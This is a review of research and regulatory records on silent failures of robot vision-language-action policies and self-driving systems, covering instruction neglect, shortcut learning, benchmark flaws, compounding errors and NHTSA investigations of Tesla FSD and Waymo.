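Fang and colleagues found the same pattern with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some tasks involve objects that had only been part of the background, and others involve objects absent from the policies' LIBERO training. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and completed the requested task in 13.2%, but it completed the scene's original task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the original task in 78.6%. When the researchers removed the familiar object from the scenes in one group of tasks and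 left the instructions unchanged, average success across the three VLAs rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies could perform some of the requested tasks, so the familiar object had been diverting them.

Hou and Zhao varied different parts of the instruction separately. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and in 21.4% on 59 new tasks in the same scenes. Its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object, 31.7% when the instruction was to open a drawer, and 11.0% when the instruction used a spatial description to specify a different copy of the same object. When only the destination changed, for instance from the plate to the stove, π0.5 failed all 260 runs.

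These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. All three papers report a sharp drop in success when the requested object changed in LIBERO-Object scenes, but π0.5 completed the new request in 5.8% of runs in LIBERO-CF, 11.5% in *Encoded but Not in Control* and 37.7% in LangGap.

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer, stricter test in another simulator. It replays the same starting state with a request for each candidate object in turn, and counts the states in which a policy chooses correctly every time. Ten policies did so in 3.9% of 1,000 states, while picking at random would reach 16%. A fixed preference produces scores below chance. With two mugs, an arm that picks at random gets both requests right a quarter of the time, but one that always takes the blue mug never does. An agent built on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the requests were clear and feasible. Two policies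 trained on the same data followed instructions about colour, which suggests that lopsided data makes the failure likely but not inevitable.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often policies choose the wrong target rather than handle the right one badly. The researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 LIBERO tasks outside the policies' training set, and one annotator sorted the failing instructions by cause. In about half of them, the policy misread a relative description such as "the middle bowl". In about a quarter, it took the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one directly, for example a can instead of the milk. Only 22 to 23% involved the right target and a misjudged distance or force. Habit doesn't explain all of the wrong choices, since some policies took "the middle bowl" to mean the bowl in the middle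 of the camera image instead of the middle of the row.

### What happens to the instruction inside the network

The wording of the instruction still affects what the policies do. *Encoded but Not in Control* also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, such as a request to find a rusty clock and bring it to a whale, and measured how often the policy still completed the original task. For π0.5, success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. Replacing only the object names with random nouns reduced π0.5's success to 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal and changed it by less than two percentage points on the other three sets. Where the scene already suggests a task, π0.5 seems to depend on the instruction having its usual sentence form, but hardly at all on the nouns being correct.

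To test whether the network loses the name of the requested object, the experimenters trained probes, small linear models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly from the activations at the positions of the instruction's words in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even though the arms mostly went elsewhere. This rules out the explanation that training on the robot tasks erases the name. It shows little more, because the name is part of the input at those positions. A probe can recover "milk" there even if the network has never connected the word with the carton in the image.

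The attention analysis asks how much the instruction contributes to the action. Attention is the mechanism by which each token (here, a piece of text, a patch of an image or a part of the action) draws information from other tokens. For action token $i$ and input token $j$, the paper adds up the contributions over all layers $l$ and all parallel attention units $h$ (called heads), then converts their size into a share:

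$$e_{ij} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{l}_{hij}\, v^{l}_{hj} W^{l}_{h}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{j'} \lVert e_{ij'} \rVert}.$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the information that token $j$ passes on, and $W$ maps it into the layer's output. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26 to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, it was about 12 to 23%.

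This kind of share measures how much information flows from the words, but not its effect. A 2% share could be enough to determine which of two mugs the robot picks, even though a share above 25% was evidently not enough to determine such a choice on LIBERO. The share also leaves out the words' indirect influence through the image tokens. In π0.5, image tokens attend to the instruction before the action tokens attend to the image, so some of the influence counted as visual may come from the words. In one example, attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped, though the paper does not claim that this attention caused the grasp.

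In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut connections inside π0.5 to test how the instruction causally affects its actions. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one but left the instruction unchanged. By a strict count, the intact model reached the requested object in 29 of 200 runs. When they cut the connection from the instruction to the image tokens, it reached the object in none. When they instead cut the direct connection from the instruction to the action tokens, the number rose to 64. The instruction therefore has two opposing effects in π0.5. Through the image tokens it guides the arm to the object, and through the direct connection it pulls the arm towards the place where that object stood in training. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct connection, because the object still stood in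 its usual place and the two effects agreed.

Some policies seem to use the request as well as the scene. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the old task's location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in the training scenes, whatever now stood there. The table above shows π0.5 going for the old target, but the results may not conflict, because the papers used different combinations of scene and request. If the old target now stands where the requested object used to be, a policy heading for either one makes the same movement. In the mug example, an arm asked for the red mug could take the blue one because people usually asked for the blue mug at this table, or because the red mug used to stand in that spot.

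### Making the instruction count

If each scene comes with one task, the obvious remedy is to demonstrate several tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5 on a real robot arm. They gave it 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no alternative demonstrations, 8 with one of each and 22 with two.

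Hou and Zhao found that the benefit of retraining shrank as they added tasks. Retraining π0.5 on a single new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0 to 28%, but with the same five new tasks and 40 original ones, it reached only 4%. A version trained on 16 new tasks and the 40 originals did no better than the unmodified policy across all 59 new tasks, with a success rate of 20.4% against 21.4%. They retrained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, so a larger effort might do better.

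The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so a policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. But when Hou and Zhao asked π0.5 to do new tasks in that scene, it completed only 30.0% of runs. It may have learned to match each of the ten original instructions to a motion without learning what the parts of the instructions mean.

Guidance changes the action at run time and leaves the policy's weights alone. The method of Fang and colleagues predicts one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

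$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the familiar blue mug is 10 centimetres to the left, at −10, and the red one is 10 centimetres to the right, at +10. Without the instruction, the policy aims for −10, and the words "red mug" shift its aim to −4. With $\omega = 1.5$, the aim becomes −1, between the mugs. With $\omega = 3$, it becomes +8, close to the red mug. If the words do not shift the aim, no value of $\omega$ helps. Large values also make the arm less accurate, and the experimenters chose 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

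On LIBERO-CF, the best version of guidance, which uses a separately trained network for the prediction without instructions, raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT, which responds less to words, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. In the real-arm experiment with four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 runs when guidance was combined with two extra demonstrations per task. The second network almost doubles memory use and increases the time to compute each action chunk from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

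Zhang and colleagues argue that this method amplifies the useful and harmful effects of the words together. Their own version treats the two routes separately. If $v$ is now the direction the network predicts at a flow-matching step, $v_g$ the part of it that depends on image tokens reading the object names, and $v_d$ the part that depends on action tokens reading the instruction directly, the corrected direction is

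$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each correction. It needs no training, though every step takes extra predictions to measure the two parts. When the requested object had swapped places with another in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

*APT* changes the order of training instead. The action expert, the part of the network that produces motion, first learns from images and actions without any instructions. The developers then add layers that process the instruction, and they train the whole policy. By then the policy should have learned what it can from the images, so further improvement has to come from the instruction. That improvement is still no larger than $H(\ell \mid v)$, so the method should help little if every scene in the data has only one task. APT's training data included 244,000 simulated pick-and-place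 runs with more than 3,000 objects, which probably helped.

Two-stage training raised the success rate on simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects to 84%, from 56% with one-stage training. On LIBERO-PRO tasks that called for a different object in a familiar scene, the best APT version succeeded in 12 to 62% of runs, depending on the task set, while π0.5 succeeded in 0 to 1%. LangForce, which trains the policy to make its actions depend more on the instruction, succeeded in 10 to 48%, but it did worse than π0.5 when the objects moved and the instruction stayed the same.

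APT and π0.5 differed most clearly when a single instruction described two tasks in a row. π0.5 failed all 20 runs, while APT succeeded in 13 of 20, with six language failures and one physical failure. Every object was familiar from training, and the two policies performed about equally well when given the tasks one at a time. APT also uses a different vision-language model and different training data, so the change in training order may not explain the whole gap.

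### Requests for objects that are not there

These remedies help a policy choose among objects that are present, but they do not teach it to refuse. If no red mug is on the table, guidance still produces a motion, and the extra demonstrations only show other objects to pick up.

The random-noun test in *Encoded but Not in Control* replaces object names in the instruction with random nouns. On LIBERO-Spatial, a request for the black bowl next to the plate could become one for the black volcano next to the umbrella. π0.5 still moved the bowl in 99.0% of runs, GR00T N1.7 in 96.6%, LingBot-VA in 90.4% and FastWAM in 73.6%. These runs count as successes in the paper because they are measured against the original task, but as responses to a request for a missing object they are silent failures. The LIBERO-Object results are harder to interpret this way because the published word list used to find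 object names does not contain ketchup, milk or orange juice, so some of those instructions may have kept the name of the target.

Requests for missing objects can cause this failure even when they are much more ordinary than a request for a volcano. The retrained policies of Jang and colleagues completed some other task in about two thirds of the runs with such ordinary requests. Better training data would probably need to pair the same request, such as one for a mug, both with scenes where the object is present and the robot should fetch it, and with scenes where the object is absent and the robot should hold still. The policy then couldn't predict the right response from the wording or the familiar scene alone.

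A robot may hold still without understanding the problem. In *APT*'s real-robot tests, π0.5 often stayed motionless when an unrelated object was already in the container, probably because the scene looked like a finished task.

Another option is to have a separate model choose the target before the arm moves. Li and colleagues tried this with an agent that selected the object and a policy that carried out the motion, and it partly restored instruction following. Such an agent could also decline. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 usually did so with better prompting in tests by Yeke and colleagues, though those tests covered plans in words, not arm movements.

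## Acting on a misread scene

A policy can choose the right object and still act on a misreading of the scene. An arm asked for the red mug may reach for the spot where the mug stood in training, and a car may wait at a green light because it is already stopped. In both cases the network has learned a pattern that held in its training data, and its behaviour looks the same as when it is right.

### Cues that accompany the right action

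Imitation learning rewards a policy for predicting what the demonstrator did, whatever the prediction is based on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the dashboard can predict braking from the light, so training does little to make it learn about pedestrians. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. A second network, trained without the dashboard in view, has to rely on the road and drives better despite having less information. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's error causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this error, since the light comes on with the brakes in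 those too.

A car's own speed can mislead a policy in the same way. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that policies in a driving simulator stopped too often and had trouble starting again. They traced this "inertia problem" to the training recordings, in which a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second while a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. Of the 300 images, only the last comes just before the car starts. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right for the other 299 (99.7%), even though it ignores the traffic light. It would score just as well on further recordings. The failure appears only when the policy drives, and a car that stays stopped at a green light raises no error signal.

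Robot policies can learn a similar rule. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student describes training a VLA for a simulated household robot. The network predicted held-out recordings well, but the robot mostly jittered in place. The network had learned to continue whatever motion the joints were already making, so it could not start the robot moving from rest. The team got around this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, at first 60% of the time, which forced the network to use the images. The student points out that this remedy requires knowing which input provides the shortcut, and the team learned this only by watching the robot fail.

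Current driving planners still depend heavily on the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that on a widely used set of recorded drives, a small network that used no camera images scored nearly as well as camera-based planners on the usual measures. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examined newer models that write out their reasoning before they plan. Removing information about the car's motion and route lowered their planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. Speed and route are legitimate inputs, so this dependence alone does not prove that a planner is using a shortcut. But a good score on recorded drives is weak evidence that the planner would react to something new on the road.

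### Moved objects

Standard robot tests rarely expose a dependence on remembered positions, because they barely change where objects start. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured starting positions in LIBERO-Object and found that in six of its ten tasks, the target starts in the same place in all 50 test scenes. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres, and every position lies within 5 millimetres of one in the training demonstrations.

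Ide and colleagues then moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres. To keep the tasks feasible, they used only placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. π0.5 and another VLA, X-VLA, had similar success rates on the standard test, at 98.2% and 97.8%, but π0.5 fell to 89.5% at the new placements and X-VLA fell to 22.1%. Retraining π0.5 on a single task left its standard success on that task at 100% but cut its success at the new placements from 93.3% to 34.7%.

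LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark introduced by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, applies larger changes to all 40 standard LIBERO tasks. It changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. In the main position test, objects swap places. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the benchmark's published scores alongside those of their own policy. Averaged over the four task sets, the success rates are:

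| Policy | Objects look different | Objects swap places | Different surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 0% | 68% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% | 53% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 59% | 86% |

OpenVLA does well when a bottle's colour changes but fails every time the bottle is moved. A policy that ignored the objects and replayed its training motion would produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues also saw this behaviour directly when they removed the salad dressing from the scene and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

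LIBERO-PRO also includes scenes in which only the target moves, by a set distance. Singh and Kanjilal ran these for π0.5 and RageVLA, with 200 runs at each distance. Along one axis of the table, the results were:

| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

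At 35 centimetres, the target was out of the arm's reach in half of the tasks, which explains most of RageVLA's final drop. The limited reach does not explain π0.5's score of zero, since RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the feasible runs.

RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, less than a tenth of π0.5's size, so scale does not explain the difference. Its developers generated about 130,000 training runs from LIBERO's demonstrations, with objects and furniture moved and rotated in nearly all of them. They also gave the network a list of the objects and their positions. They did not test these two changes separately. To check whether the policy uses the list, they gave each object another object's position while leaving the camera images correct. Success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. RageVLA therefore acts on the positions it receives, so a wrong entry could send the arm smoothly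 to the wrong place.

Overall scores on LIBERO-PRO can hide these failures because they average easy and hard changes. OpenVLA scores 52% overall, although it solved none of the tests with swapped objects or changed tasks. RageVLA scores 72% and a larger version scores 73%, while π0.5 scores 53%. *CogACT2* (2026) reports an average of 63.2% for its own policy, excluding the tests in different surroundings. RageVLA's average without those tests would be about 69%.

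Systems in which a language model directs the robot also do well on the hard changes. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter planner to call on a VLA for individual movements. The planner succeeded in 71.0% of runs with swapped objects or changed tasks, compared with 50.0% for the VLA alone. It had practised on the same modified tasks from other starting positions, so its test was easier than the other policies' test. In ASPIRE, a system described by Singh and Kanjilal, a language model writes and debugs a program for each task, and the strongest model comes close to full success. In one comparison, the two most successful models took roughly an hour and cost 12 to 18 dollars per task.

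The published LIBERO-PRO scores of 0 to 1% on tests that change the task probably overstate how badly π0.5 follows instructions. The usual software takes the instruction from a file name that still describes the old task. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5's success rate rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction, though it still failed about three quarters of the corrected runs.

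### Changed cameras and lighting

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of visual changes. Its 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks change the camera viewpoint, lighting, object layout, robot's starting pose, background, image noise and wording of the instruction. The first three rows below come from *LIBERO-Plus*, and the scores for π0.5 come from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Object layout | Robot's starting pose |
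|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |

A new camera viewpoint shifts every object in the image even though nothing on the table has moved. A policy that has learned to link image positions to arm movements will then reach for the wrong place. Lighting matters less for policies with a second camera on the robot's wrist, which gives a close view of the object. Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, and three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. OpenVLA has no wrist camera, which probably explains much of its collapse under new lighting.

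The scores for object layout look better than those on LIBERO-PRO because they combine two kinds of change. Some variants only add distracting objects, which several policies handled well. Others move the target, and success fell much further on those.

The newest policies have closed most of the gap on this benchmark. CogACT2 succeeds in 94.6% of LIBERO-Plus runs, compared with 99.4% on the unchanged tasks. Scores for older policies depend a good deal on how researchers set them up. With changed cameras, π0 scored 13.8% in the original entry and 61.0% in a rerun that ΔWAM lists. Ide and colleagues found that the benchmark's software adds stray text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 84.7% of its instructions. Removing the text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA by 18 to 52 percentage points, depending on the version and task set. The other eight policies changed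 by at most 8.2 points. A low LIBERO-Plus score for SmolVLA may therefore be due more to the text than to the camera.

Faulty equipment can reduce success more than a new viewpoint does. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and errors in the robot's reading of its own position. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most on average, to 33% of its normal level. The strength of a disturbance can matter more than its type. For example, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur but 0.5% under strong blur.

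### Reaching for a remembered position

When the arm misses a target that has moved, the network may have encoded the new position incorrectly, or encoded it correctly but not used it. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in OpenVLA-OFT. They trained a probe on 50,000 samples to predict the positions of the relevant objects from the activations in the network's eighth layer. They then ran 300 LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered layouts and compared how far the probe's estimate and the point where the gripper first closed were from the object's true position.

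| Runs | Error of the probe | Error of the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In failed runs, the gripper closed more than three times as far from the object as the probe's estimate was. The paper concludes that the network perceives the scene accurately and that the fault lies entirely in the step from perception to motion. The figures support a weaker claim, because the probe's error also tripled in failed runs, to 10.4 centimetres (12.4 in the paper's text), which is enough to miss a mug. The probe also doesn't show that the rest of the network can use the information. Still, perception alone is unlikely to account for a 35-centimetre miss when a small probe can get within about 10. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used a different method and found a similar pull towards remembered positions in π0.5.

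Zhang, Park and colleagues turned the probe into a monitor, also called ProbeAct, that runs alongside the policy. It registers a failed grasp if the gripper closes completely, or if the hand rises while the tracked object stays on the table. After a first failure it pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails again in the same region, the monitor marks a sphere of radius $r$ around the failure point $c$ as a place to avoid. For a hand at position $x$, it computes

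$$h(x) = \lVert x - c\rVert^2 - r^2,$$

which is positive outside the sphere. The policy's proposed movement $u$ may proceed unchanged if it satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top u \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the hand may approach. Otherwise the monitor makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. For example, take a radius of 5 centimetres, a hand 6 centimetres from the centre, and $\gamma = 1$. Then $h = 36 - 25 = 11$, and the gradient has length 12 and points away from the centre. A proposed movement of 2 centimetres towards the centre gives $-24$, which is below the limit of $-11$. The monitor shortens the movement to $11/12$, or about 0.9 centimetres, and the hand stays just outside the sphere.

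Adding the ProbeAct monitor raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. In one set of 2,591 tasks, the policy completed 1,643 both with and without the monitor, failed 724 both ways, and completed 151 only with the monitor. By elimination, the other 73 must be tasks that the policy completed on its own but failed with the monitor. The monitor also needs a physical sign of failure, such as an empty gripper, before it can intervene, so the arm has usually missed at least once by then.

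### Small errors that build up

Even in a familiar scene, a policy's own small errors can carry it into situations that no one demonstrated. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that in the situations the demonstrator visited, the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the demonstrator $\pi^*$ with average probability $\varepsilon$. A run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

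$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The square arises because a longer run has more steps at which an error can happen and more later steps that each error can affect. After the first error, the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, where the low error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer applies.

For a policy with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, the bound allows an expected 10 bad steps in a run of 100 steps and 250 in a run of 500. If the policy never recovers from its first error and every step from then on is bad, the expected number is 4.9 in the short run and 107 in the long one. The long run has five times as many steps but about 22 times as many bad ones. If the policy instead recovered at once from every error, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.5. The ability to recover therefore matters far more than a slightly lower error rate, but a policy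 learns little about recovery from demonstrations that mostly go well.

This bound treats each action as either the demonstrator's or a different one, but robot commands are continuous, and nearly all of them differ slightly from the demonstrator's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. This holds even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and the robot's dynamics are stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own. Demonstrations that all follow nearly the same path do not show how the demonstrator would correct a deviation from it, so a policy can match the recorded actions closely and still enlarge a small deviation.

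An example with invented numbers shows why such a run can look normal throughout. The hand starts 1 millimetre off its intended path to the red mug, and the deviation grows by 5% with each step. The hand is 11 millimetres off after 50 steps and 13 centimetres off after 100, when it may be approaching the blue mug. No single step adds more than 7 millimetres. π0.5 sends 50 commands a second, so the 100 steps take two seconds. A monitor that compares each command with the one before would detect only smooth motion. The policy has no record of the intended path either, and plans each movement from the hand's current position.

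The exponential result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and always give the same action for it. It does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at once (action chunks) or sample their actions at random, or when the demonstrations are varied enough. Simchowitz and colleagues see this as one reason why action chunks and related sampling methods work well in practice. Policies such as π0.5 use both, so their errors need not grow exponentially.

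A policy that carries out longer chunks of actions makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong, but it acts on older images. Experiments have favored both long and short chunks. In the student's household project, a policy that computed a new plan at every step and averaged its recent predictions succeeded in about 30% of navigation tasks. When it carried out 50 actions before using a new image, it succeeded in all of them. The student thinks the first version did worse because it had no memory of what it was doing and kept switching plans, for example by trying to reopen a door while walking through it. In Ide and colleagues' tests of π0.5 with moved objects, however, cutting the number of actions between images from 50 to 10 raised success from 40.2% to 89.5%.

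### Plausible answers without usable images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models often gave plausible answers about driving scenes when the images were damaged or missing, based on general knowledge or hints in the question. The team tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark they built from 19,200 images and 20,498 questions with answers. They gave the models clean images, images damaged by effects such as fog, darkness or a failed camera, and no images.

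Ordinary scoring can reward such answers. If most cars in a data set are driving straight ahead, "it is going straight" will usually be right, whether or not the car is visible to the model. When a car turns across the road, the same answer will be wrong but sound just as confident. Xie and colleagues suggest using the models' ability to detect that an image is damaged, which could turn some of these silent errors into signalled ones.

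A model may use its cameras more when it plans a path than when it answers questions, as AutoVLA did in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. But AutoVLA still produced a path from blank images.

### Errors of understanding and errors of execution

A real-robot study from June 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, counted errors of understanding and execution separately. It tested three VLAs and ACT, an imitation method without language pretraining, on a low-cost arm. The four tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task and then attempted it 20 times, for 320 attempts in all.

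The study measures misunderstanding as "state mismatch", in which the policy keeps acting on a wrong assumption about the scene without detecting the error. For example, the arm may move towards the box after failing to pick up the snack.

| Policy | Success rate | State mismatch, share of failed runs | Unstable grasp, share of failed runs | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 45.7% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
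| Wall-X | 51.3% | 61.5% | 100% | 20.5% |
| ACT | 33.8% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 70.4% | 92.6% | 3.2% |

Execution errors were more common than misjudgments of the situation for three of the four policies, but better policies differed from worse ones mainly in how often they misjudged the situation. Both kinds of error can occur in the same run. According to the paper, each failed run has one main cause, but the reported percentages add up to far more than 100. In all nine of π0.5's failed packing runs, the evaluators recorded an unstable grasp, repeated movements and a state mismatch. A likely sequence is that the grip slips and the policy continues as if it were still holding the object.

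The study's definitions suggest that errors of understanding are more likely than execution errors to be silent, though it did not measure whether any alarm would have gone off. A failed grasp often leaves a physical sign, such as the arm repeating the same movement, but a misread scene leaves none when the resulting motion is physically sound. An execution error can also become silent if the policy continues as if the grip had held and no sensor checks it.

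## Silent failures recorded on public roads

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulators and laboratories, where the experimenters know which action was right and can count every mistake. No one can do that on public roads, where a failure usually becomes known because a car crashed, a bystander filmed it, or the operator found a pattern in its own data and had to report it. In the United States, the reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Its files describe failures in Teslas, whose drivers must supervise the software, and in Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver.

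### Poor visibility that the car did not detect

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. This simple failure detector checks whether the images are good enough to drive by, but not whether a particular manoeuvre is right.

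NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's FSD. When it closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026, it had counted nine such crashes, with one death and one reported injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes found through Tesla's answers to NHTSA, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

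Glare can make the driving software and the detector meant to catch its errors fail at the same time. If glare washes out the part of the image that contains the car ahead, the software may treat the lane as empty and keep its speed. The detector may miss the error because it relies on the same cameras, and a washed-out image of an empty road can look much like one of a road with a car on it.

An attentive driver can often see fog or dust without an alert, so these failures were not necessarily silent for the driver. But in a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the conditions impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

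Most of these crashes came to light through reports that a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to file for certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was active. Seven of the nine cases came from such reports or from the media, and two from Tesla. Reporting can take months. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher than nine.

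Tesla started work on an update to the detector the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though an earlier alert does not guarantee that the driver brakes in time. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

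NHTSA (2026) has upgraded its investigation of Tesla's self-driving system to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which focuses on whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and is a step NHTSA must take before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). The news site Teslarati reported that the agency would also look at six more recent incidents that might be related.

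In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for emails, meeting notes and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had handed over earlier. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title alone does not establish what Tesla knew about the risk.

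In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It requests the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct and false detections, and every change Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Such changes can make a car more pleasant to drive, but raising a threshold to avoid false alarms usually means the detector misses more real problems. For each crash, NHTSA asks how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact.

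In the letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One is Tesla's claim in a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome since. NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations by FSD in a separate case that began with 58 incidents.

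### Closed lanes, missed or outweighed

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so the software has to recognise a closed lane itself, or at least recognise that it needs advice from a person working remotely. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, which led to a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard.

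The problem returned in the autumn, after Waymo had updated every car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eleven more events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th |
| April 20 | A Waymo safety committee begins to review these events, and later restricts freeway driving |
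| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
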